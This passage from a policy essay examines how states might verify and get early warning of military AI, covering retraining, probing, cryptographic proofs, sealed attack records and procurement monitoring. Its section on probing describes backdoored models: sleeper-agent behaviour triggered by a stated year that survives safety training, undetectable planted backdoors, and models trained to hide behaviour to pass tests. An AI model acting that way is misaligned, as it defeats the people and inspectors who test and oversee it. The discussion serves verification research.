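The comparison is difficult because two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same weights. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. Even if the inspectors copy these random choices, chips round their results and may add the same figures in a different order each time. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and such differences can grow over many thousands of steps. The inspectors therefore have to compare how the two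 models behave and allow for some variation. Suppose they retrain the model five times on the data the state declared, and these versions recognise between 91% and 94% of tanks, while the state's own model recognises 93%. An honest state could get that result, but a state that had secretly added a few hundred pictures might well get it too.

Researchers have removed this variation for small models. In "Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism" (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh obtained exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia chip. They calculated more precisely than necessary, rounded the results and recorded the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. Their image model had 23 million weights and their language model 117 million. A munition has to carry its recognition model on board, so the model could well be a similar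 size. Exact retraining looks feasible for such software if the state keeps the necessary records from the start of training. To retrain the largest language models, inspectors would need roughly as much computing power as the developer used, as well as all of its data.

Later changes to the model weaken the test further. Engineers may compress a model to fit the munition's chip, and they retrain it when the enemy repaints its vehicles. Each change produces different weights, so a perfect match before an update is no evidence about the version in use afterward. Inspectors could repeat the test after every update, but they would then receive each new batch of images, which would keep revealing what the army knows about its enemy. If they skip an update, they could miss a violation, because adding a category to a trained model can take far less data and computing power than the original training.

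### Probing with chosen inputs

In Reinhold's other main test, inspectors choose inputs, such as pictures of soldiers in a field, beside a lorry and in a trench, and record how the model classifies them. They need neither the data nor the code, and the host can keep the model on its own computer throughout. If the model marks the soldiers as targets, the inspectors have found a violation.

If a munition's model ignores the people in a few hundred test pictures, inspectors can't conclude that it always will. The test can easily miss a rare behaviour, and a cheating state can hide one on purpose. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A munition's model could similarly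 be trained to ignore people until somebody changed a setting.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) that a developer can hide a backdoor in a model so that an inspector who can only feed it inputs has no practical chance of finding one that activates the backdoor. The proof assumes that standard digital signatures are secure. Testing more inputs or comparing the model's answers with those of a clean model would not help, because the answers would match on every input the inspectors were likely to try.

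Comparing the weights would help, so exact retraining is worth working on. But Goldwasser and colleagues also showed, for one simple type of model, that a cheat can plant a trigger just by choosing the supposedly random numbers used in training. The two states would therefore have to generate those numbers together before training starts.

Probing is most useful alongside a full account of the training data. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* warns that suppliers could train a model on the test material, or hide its behaviour, to pass a safety test. Fujimoto and Benz are pessimistic about verifying the largest models. Nuclear inspectors could distinguish two missiles that looked identical by measuring neutrons, but there is no accepted way to verify whether an advanced model would recommend a catastrophic escalation.

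### What can the AI command?

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by asking the simpler question of whether a machine contains AI and what that AI can command. In *AI Verification*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes dividing a weapon into two kinds of zone. A "quarantine zone" stays closed to inspectors, who assume it contains AI. A "verification zone" is open to them and holds the parts that AI must not control.

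In the loitering munition, the camera, navigation and recognition model could stay closed to inspectors. The part that starts the final dive would be open, and inspectors would trace every channel through which it can receive an order. A small program called a checkpoint would control what passes between the closed and open zones. It might accept a target's coordinates from the recognition model, but an order to attack only from the radio. Mittelsteadt expects such a program to be simple enough for an inspector to understand, unlike a model with 23 million weights.

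Engineers would have to design the munition this way from the start. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide up, that a checkpoint could slow them down, and that openness can make them easier to hack. Inspectors can also trace an order to the radio but can't confirm that a person gave it. A computer at the control station could approve every attack within a millisecond and the munition would receive the same signal, so the treaty would have to cover the control station too.

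Mittelsteadt also suggests checking for specialised AI chips before trying anything more intrusive. This works better for large drones than for small ones, which may need only an ordinary processor. The check has also become less informative since 2021, because many ordinary processors now include circuits for AI. Having such a chip would not violate the imagined treaty, which allows the munition to use AI to recognise vehicles.

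Inspectors would also want to know whether the weapon had changed since their visit. They could keep a hash of the approved software, which reveals none of the code, and compare it with a new one later. A matching hash would show that the file is the same, but someone would still have to check that the weapon is running that file. Mittelsteadt proposes an alternative, a sensor that measures the faint radiation from the weapon's electronics and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, nearly the same method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.

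That figure does not apply to AI. A model retrained to recognise people may perform the same sequence of calculations with different numbers, so its radiation could look much the same. Worn chips and nearby radar jammers could also cause false alarms. Mittelsteadt describes his paper as "a list of possibilities, not answers", and the sensor he imagines for treaty inspections is theoretical.

### Sealed records of attacks

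Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, gave up on proving in advance that a remotely operated weapon has no autonomous mode. Such a weapon may already be able to find and track targets by itself, so removing the operator could be as simple as changing a software setting. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that even if an army let inspectors read its software and they found nothing wrong, it could quickly upload another version. Both papers propose checking attacks afterwards instead:

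1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A device called a glass box, whose design is public, computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command.
3. The station sends the hash to the weapon, where another glass box stores it along with the time of firing.
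4. An international organisation collects the hashes during regular inspections.
5. Months later, it asks for the full records of some attacks and checks that they still match the hashes.

A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack. The times would show whether the command came before the shot, and the hash on the weapon would show that the weapon and the control station were in contact. For a munition that destroys itself, the control station would have to store everything. Altmann wants further work on the rules for such weapons.

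The method can also fail. A state could stage a recording before hashing it, and the hash would still match. It could also keep some weapons without glass boxes, though Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person or swarms too large for the number of operators. Even a genuine record might show an operator approving forty attacks in a minute, which a treaty that requires only approval would allow.

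These records provide no evidence about research, but they would affect design, because engineers would have to build the glass boxes into the weapon and its control station. Inspectors could check for the boxes before a state fields the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann also expect that a state would need large trials to make a fully autonomous weapon effective, and would struggle to hide them. That is plausible for swarms of large drones, but less so for a single munition, because satellite images of its test flights would reveal little.

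### Counting computing power

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on compute because a state's chips are easier to check than its intentions. A monitor would record how many advanced chips a state has and how much computation it uses for training. This monitoring would also cover companies and universities, so critics fear that it would hold back innovation, invade privacy and concentrate power.

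Fujimoto and Benz propose overseeing computing power only in military AI. They think that more compute may be more closely linked to specific risks in military systems than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this for autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the link is strong, states could build a tamper-resistant system that monitors the computing power their armed forces use and perhaps limits it. They present the link as a hypothesis and report no results.

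The restriction would make compute monitoring less intrusive but easier to evade. An army could train its model in a commercial data centre, or adapt a civilian model with very little extra computation. Small models are an even bigger problem because training them takes so little computation. A standard image-recognition model needs roughly 10^18 to 10^19 calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25, at least a million times as many. A limit low enough to cover the munition's software would therefore also cover many student projects. Monitoring compute makes more sense for the large models that might advise a general staff.

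### Why states refuse access

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep paying for arms races because the inspections needed for an agreement would reveal too much to a rival. Inspections could remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why states don't agree to stop. But an agreement has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating and secure enough not to help the rival win a war, and sometimes no level of access achieves both.

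They express the transparency requirement mathematically. For a state that admits no inspectors, leaving out a discount for future gains, the condition is roughly:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what the state would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a state that cheats expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

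In an example with invented numbers, λ is 10%, G is 30, k is 1 and S is 10. Cheating then has an expected gain of 2, and to deter it the rival must detect at least 11% of failed attempts. If spies and satellites would detect only 5%, the rival needs inspectors. But if the access needed to reach 11% also showed the rival how to jam the state's munitions, the state might be safer without a deal, even if it had no intention of cheating.

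The model assumes that a successful programme becomes known immediately and that monitors never raise false alarms. Neither assumption fits AI well. An army can install better targeting software without outsiders noticing, and a civilian project may look like a military one. In the invented example, if success stayed secret, the rival would have to detect 20% of all attempts instead of 11% of the failed ones. Monitoring AI should therefore require more access than the model suggests.

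Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in history. They argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after 1991, even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them because it did not trust Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

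### Civilian, military or both

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies to find out why some are harder to control than others. One variable is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When the two are hard to tell apart, a monitor has to inspect more closely. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, close inspection also reveals much that has nothing to do with the treaty.

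| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states limit access, but need less of it |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections and can often tolerate them | Drones and cyber weapons: the "dead zone", where agreements almost always failed |

A general-purpose language model falls into the dead zone because the same model can summarise court judgments or intelligence reports, and inspecting it closely would reveal a company's most valuable secrets. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* points out that civilian developers do not design products with military uses in mind, which makes misuse hard to anticipate. It adds that defence agencies actively look for such uses, and mentions China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to integrate the defence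 sector with the wider economy. In the United States, Maven's use of Claude also blurs the line between civilian and military AI.

Some parts of military AI are easier to separate from civilian technology, however. Labelled pictures of a rival's rocket launchers have few civilian uses, so an inspector could recognise their purpose at once. The circuit that releases a weapon is also specific to weapons. These parts resemble the nuclear case more than the cyber one, because they need close inspection but are narrow enough for a state to separate from the rest of its economy.

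The National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute sceptical of arms control, rejected the whole approach in July 2026. It argued that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that it is a category error to treat it as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. This is a good argument against a ceiling on "military AI", but a much weaker one against a rule about which part of a munition may order an attack. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) also considers a ban on all military uses of AI infeasible because the technology is so widely available.

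### Can better monitoring make matters worse?

It seems obvious that better monitoring technology should make agreements easier, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already warned that the information a state collects to check compliance can also help its spies. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that with AI this could become a feedback loop. His example is an agreement in which China and the United States declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of compute, and allow monitoring of it. The loop might run as follows:

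1. A state fears that its rival will learn more than whether it is complying, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. The rival is less certain that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the state's original fear.

AI helps a rival infer secrets from inspection data more quickly, because software that is better at finding a hidden training run is also better at drawing other conclusions from the same data. Regular reports on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and gaps in the reports could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. If the rival combines the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, it may work out when a new model will be ready. The inspected state also has to consider what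 future software could find in data that the rival has stored.

Daley traces the political part of the loop to nuclear test-ban talks in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. No scientific result required either number, so each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

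Daley has no AI agreement to test his argument on, and the loop is not inevitable. States gave nuclear inspectors more access after the failure in Iraq, even though inspections carried a risk of espionage then too. The loop is most likely when the two sides are rivals and the technology is in the dead zone. China and the United States are rivals, and their most capable models are in that zone. Daley also acknowledges that a state has little reason to join an agreement if it expects its lead to last.

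### Showing less

States could inspect one another's research through managed access, in which the host decides how inspectors get their evidence. In chemical inspections, for example, a host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. An AI laboratory could put a munition's model on a computer with no network connection and let inspectors test it on pictures, giving them only a yes or no for each. The laboratory would not reveal the model's weights or training data.

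Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much. An inspector could show the model soldiers in 500 camouflage patterns to test compliance, but could also use the same method with tanks to find out how to hide them. The two states would therefore have to agree beforehand on the kind and number of pictures. These limits would also make it easier to hide a violation. Managed access can improve the trade-off between transparency and security, but cannot remove it.

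Cryptography can reduce the leak further. With a zero-knowledge proof, a state can show that a statement about a secret file is true without revealing the file. The state would first commit to one version of its model by giving inspectors a code similar to a hash. When inspectors supplied a picture, the state would return the model's answer and a proof that the committed version had produced it, so it could not secretly substitute a more innocuous model for the inspection.

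Researchers have made such proofs work on real models. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in "zkLLM" (2024) that they could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Proving how a model was trained is much slower. In "Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks" (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 104 days.

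Researchers have also made progress on checking which model is running. In "DiFR" (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues compared a language model's output with that of a trusted copy that used the same random numbers. They could reliably detect a heavily compressed version from 300 tokens, or fragments of words. This method is useful against a supplier that quietly substitutes a cheaper model, but the inspector needs a copy of the real one. A defence ministry would not give a rival that copy, so the two states would need a computer that both trusted and neither could secretly read.

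Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he does not think it shows that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. The mathematics also cannot show that the munition carries the committed model, or that no other model exists.

| Method | What researchers have demonstrated | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | Identical weights for small models on different chips | Retraining a rival's military model |
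| Cryptographic proofs | Proofs about a model's answers, and slow proofs about its training | Linking the proven model to the one in a weapon |
| Radiation sensors | Detection of malicious software | Detection of a retrained model |
| Verification zones | Separation of parts inside ordinary computers | A weapon built for foreign inspection |
| Sealed attack records | Recording and hashing, which are routine | Glass boxes on weapons, and an organisation to check them |
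| Military compute monitoring | Measurement of computing power | Evidence that military risk rises with compute |

### Trying it out together

Before negotiating a treaty, rivals could test whether the proposals in the last column work. Altmann suggests following the example of joint nuclear projects such as the UK–Norway Initiative, in which a nuclear and a non-nuclear state practised verifying the dismantling of a warhead without revealing its design. Daley's model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Those methods later became part of the test-ban treaty's verification system. He wants AI trials to be much quicker, perhaps beginning with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The trials should measure what a method detects, how quickly it does so and what else it reveals.

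Such a trial could be run without military secrets. One team could train twenty models to recognise tractors and secretly teach ten of them to recognise cyclists as well. The other team would try to identify those ten, first by probing the models, then with the training data, and finally by exact retraining. The organisers would count the correct answers, the false accusations and the facts about the models that the inspectors learned but did not need. With only ten altered models, the percentages would be rough, but they would be more useful to negotiators than guesses.

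A trial cannot settle how much doubt governments should accept, and they may want less monitoring than the methods allow. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) expects states to be less willing to pay for verification of AI treaties than of nuclear ones, as long as they consider AI a less urgent danger. Russia opposes intrusive inspections even for nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, which proposes using satellites and other remote sensors instead. Although these sensors can count missile silos, they cannot examine a model's training data.

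AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, concludes from past arms control that lighter verification is more feasible for AI than intrusive inspection. But it also finds that depth of access is among the factors that most affect whether verification works, so the system states find easiest to accept may tell them little. However, a 2026 book by Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can lead rivals to sign agreements they would otherwise avoid, and sometimes to accept intensive verification. If verification methods are still untested when that happens, negotiators may have to settle for declarations that nobody can check.

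## How much warning of new capabilities could monitoring give?

Even a declaration that nobody can check may be useful if it comes early enough for a rival to prepare. Useful warning is the time between detecting a capability and its use, less the time needed to respond:

useful warning = (date of first use − date of detection) − response time

Suppose an army learns of a new enemy drone two years before the enemy uses it. If a defence takes 18 months to build, the army has six months to spare. If it takes three years, the army has no defence for the first year the drone is in use. A government can therefore gain as much from responding faster as from detecting sooner.

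### A twelve-year weapon and a thirty-day model

Large weapon programmes usually give monitors plenty of time. In 2026 the GAO, which audits the Pentagon for Congress, found that major American programmes took more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon's faster pathways for prototyping and fielding are meant to take five years, but some programmes entered them with immature technology and fell behind. These figures cover American weapons of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to how long another country's AI project would take.

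Even a long development programme can give little warning of a new capability. Satellites may photograph a new uncrewed aircraft for years, but engineers may add the software that selects its targets only in the last few months.

Adapting an existing civilian model can take far less time. The Chinese company DeepSeek startled the AI industry in January 2025 by matching American competitors at a fraction of the cost, according to DroneXL (2025). In February the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a syndicated Reuters report. In March a military unit in Anhui province requested a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack", according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. These dates do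 not prove that adaptation took only a month or two, because Norinco may have used an older DeepSeek model and the Anhui unit had only requested a system.

The United States wants to move just as quickly. A January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, orders officials to get the latest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. This is a target, which the Pentagon may not meet. But much of the groundwork is in place before a new model appears, because in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

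The table compares the cases. The dates of first use come from the American average and targets, and the other numbers are invented.

| Case | First sign | First use | Response time | Useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon at the average pace | Year 2 | Year 12 | 6 years | 4 years |
| Weapon on a fast pathway | Year 1 | Year 5 | 6 years | −2 years |
| Adapted civilian model | Day of release | 30 days later | 150 days | −120 days |

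The last case is less hopeless if the developer lets anyone download the model, as DeepSeek does. A rival army can then test the model for weaknesses before knowing who will adapt it or for what purpose. It cannot do this with a model that runs only on a company's own computers or on a classified network.

### Where the signs appear

Most signs of a military AI project appear at a particular stage of its life cycle, and each source misses something.

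| Source | When a signal appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Research | Secret work, and whether any army wants the result |
| Patents | Research and design, but publication often comes later | Whether anyone built the invention |
| Hiring | Research onwards | Which product the new staff will work on |
| Budgets | The first request for money | Secret spending, and small software projects inside larger items |
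| Procurement notices | From the statement of need to the award of a contract | Classified and in-house work, and whether the product succeeded |
| Data centres | Training | The model's purpose, and models small enough to train elsewhere |
| Test ranges | Field trials | Indoor tests, and whether software or a person chose the target |
| Voluntary declarations | Whenever the state chooses | Whatever the state leaves out |
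| Intelligence | Potentially any stage | Projects that no agent or sensor reaches |

Papers and patents can give early warning of new capabilities, but their claims can be exaggerated. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, according to the report carried by NDTV. Its journalists also found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that can recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help, but could not establish whether all the products they had read about existed.

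Daley points out that a very large training run needs so many chips and so much power and coordination that it can leave evidence at data centres before the model is finished. Adapting the finished model for military use takes far fewer chips and much less power and coordination.

Secret intelligence may be the only way to find a small, hidden software project. But a government can seldom publish what it knows without exposing how it found out, so it is a poor way to reassure a parliament or persuade a third country. Open sources are better for that, even though they reveal less.

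### Reading China's procurement notices

Two studies from CSET, the Georgetown University centre, show how much open sources can reveal. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published between January 2023 and December 2024. The contracts drew bids from 3,789 organisations, of which 1,560 won at least one.

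The 2,090 notices that included a value added up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Contracts that small would not show up in a national defence budget of several hundred billion dollars. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, so an analyst who watched only traditional arms makers would have missed many suppliers.

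The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports a 16% increase, but it is about 20%. Part of the increase could reflect a change in how much the PLA publishes. The dataset is also missing a set of contracts from early 2023 and contains nothing classified.

Requests for proposals give earlier warning than contract awards because they describe what an army wants before it has chosen a supplier. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. The PLA often wanted results within three to six months of signing a contract, and the small budgets suggest that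 many projects were experiments.

The 9,000 requests include some for virtual reality equipment and data collection, which the researchers counted as AI-related, but they found none for major weapons systems. They used a language model to help sort and translate the documents, but checked the original Chinese when analysing them. They do not know which products worked or which ones the PLA adopted. The requests have also disappeared from the internet, so other researchers cannot easily check the findings, and the PLA may be harder to study in future.

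The study appeared in February 2026, 14 months after the newest requests. By then, many of the six-month projects would have ended. An intelligence agency that read each request on the day it appeared could have had those six months of warning, plus the time the PLA needed to choose a supplier and turn a prototype into something its units could use.

### How quickly an indicator ages

A delay of 14 months matters more for AI than for most weapons. According to the Department of War memorandum, American forces cannot rely on models that are "months or years old". Suppose, as an invented example, that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every six months. In 14 months it would grow about fivefold (2^(14/6) ≈ 5). If progress is close to that fast, a request from December 2024 is a poor guide to what a supplier could deliver in February 2026.

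Training compute also becomes less informative over time because more efficient methods let developers get the same ability from less computation. A training run below an agreed threshold may therefore produce a model that the threshold was meant to cover. Daley adds that newer models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. A monitor who watched only training would miss that improvement. He still considers training compute a sensible indicator for now, as long as states keep revising what they monitor.

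### Exchanging information about research

Information exchanges are among the confidence-building measures that Persi Paoli and colleagues list for military AI. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes several forms that would require no inspectors:

- States could publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular systems can do.
- Officers could privately ask their counterparts about worrying investments, such as automation in nuclear operations.
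- Academics could hold unofficial talks that commit no government to anything.
- Civilian scientists from rival countries could do joint research on AI safety.

CNAS offers these as ideas to examine, not recommendations, and discusses their drawbacks. Private talks between officers are hardest to arrange when two states trust each other least. Sharing test methods may help a rival build more reliable weapons. Whether that is bad depends on whether an enemy's reliable weapon is more dangerous than one that might attack by mistake.

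States also need to agree on what they are worried about. Puscas argues in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, that managing the risks of AI requires a shared vocabulary for them. The report categorizes those risks and leaves the choice of measures to later discussions.

Most of these exchanges would give little warning, because a description of how a state tests its weapons contains no date. A yearly list of military AI projects would be more useful if it gave each project's purpose, current stage and the earliest year the armed forces might use it. States could omit projects, as they have from older treaty declarations, but rivals could compare the list with procurement notices. If a state declared two projects on target recognition and its army had published forty requests for such software, other governments would have good reason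 to ask about the rest.

### A warning in exchange for a warning

Daley's imagined agreement between China and the United States would go further by requiring both to declare large training runs in advance, but it would not limit what either could build. Each would give up the chance to surprise the other and would be less likely to be surprised itself.

He thinks this bargain is plausible if both states expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency effort to catch up could cost more than secrecy is worth. A state that is behind has an obvious reason to want warning, but the leader has one only if it might fall behind later.

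A simple calculation, which is not Daley's, shows how this affects the leader's decision. Suppose that surprising its rival with the next breakthrough would be worth 10 to the leader, while being surprised would cost it 30. If q is its chance of making that breakthrough first, the leader should prefer mutual warning when

(1 − q) × 30 > q × 10

This is true when q is below 75%. If the breakthrough would instead bring lasting dominance worth 100, the leader should accept only when q is below about 23%. So the leader's answer depends on how decisive it expects the next advance to be and how confident it is of getting there first.

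American policy does not suggest that Washington currently sees its position this way. The Department of War memorandum aims to increase the country's "Military AI Dominance" and calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". A government that expected to lose its lead soon might find the bargain more attractive, but it would probably not say so in public.

The bargain could improve the worst case in the table. If a state declared a training run five months before it released the model, a rival that needed 150 days to respond would have 30 days to spare instead of being 120 days late. But the declaration would reveal only that a powerful model was coming, so the rival would still have to guess its military use.

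A secret training run would remove even that warning. Daley writes that a system that detects such a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring that continues during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties such as closer inspections or the loss of market access. States would have to accept these measures despite their fear that monitoring would expose other secrets.

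### Does insight calm the competition or speed it up?

Governments that know little about a rival's weapons have reason to plan for the worst. CNAS argues that armies may cut testing short because they believe others are doing the same, which could leave both sides with unsafe systems. It mentions the hurried introduction of poison gas in the First World War as a possible precedent, but has no data on AI. Early insight into what rivals are doing could remove that reason to rush.

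The Cold War "missile gap" is better evidence that insight can correct an exaggerated fear. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The new estimate removed the fear, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Launchers are also much easier to count than AI models.

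The CSET research shows how the same evidence can support both restraint and haste. Probasco and colleagues think continued monitoring helps to "right-size" the challenge from China, and their findings include small budgets and many experiments. But they also conclude that China's short deadlines should encourage the United States to reform its purchasing and experiment faster. McFaul and Bresnick cite documents including a Chinese laboratory's request for 16 restricted Nvidia chips to argue for tighter limits on China's access to American computing power.

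A country can also use what it learns about a rival to decide what to build. The Pentagon's Open Arsenal project aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years", according to the Department of War memorandum. The PLA's interest in finding American submarines suggests that it, too, chooses some projects by studying its rival's strengths.

None of this proves that better information has accelerated military AI. The American examples are recommendations and plans, and the Pentagon already believes it is in a race, so it would probably hurry anyway. The evidence that better information has a calming effect is no stronger. It rests largely on an argument about fear and on one case from the missile age.

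The effect probably depends on what the rival learns. A test schedule that shows a system is years from use can calm the rival, while a design gives the rival's engineers something to copy. To reassure a rival without helping it copy the system, states could exchange dates, stages of testing and limits on use, and keep designs and training data secret. But even a date can speed up the competition, because a government that expects its rival to field a drone swarm in 2030 may decide to have its own ready by 2029.
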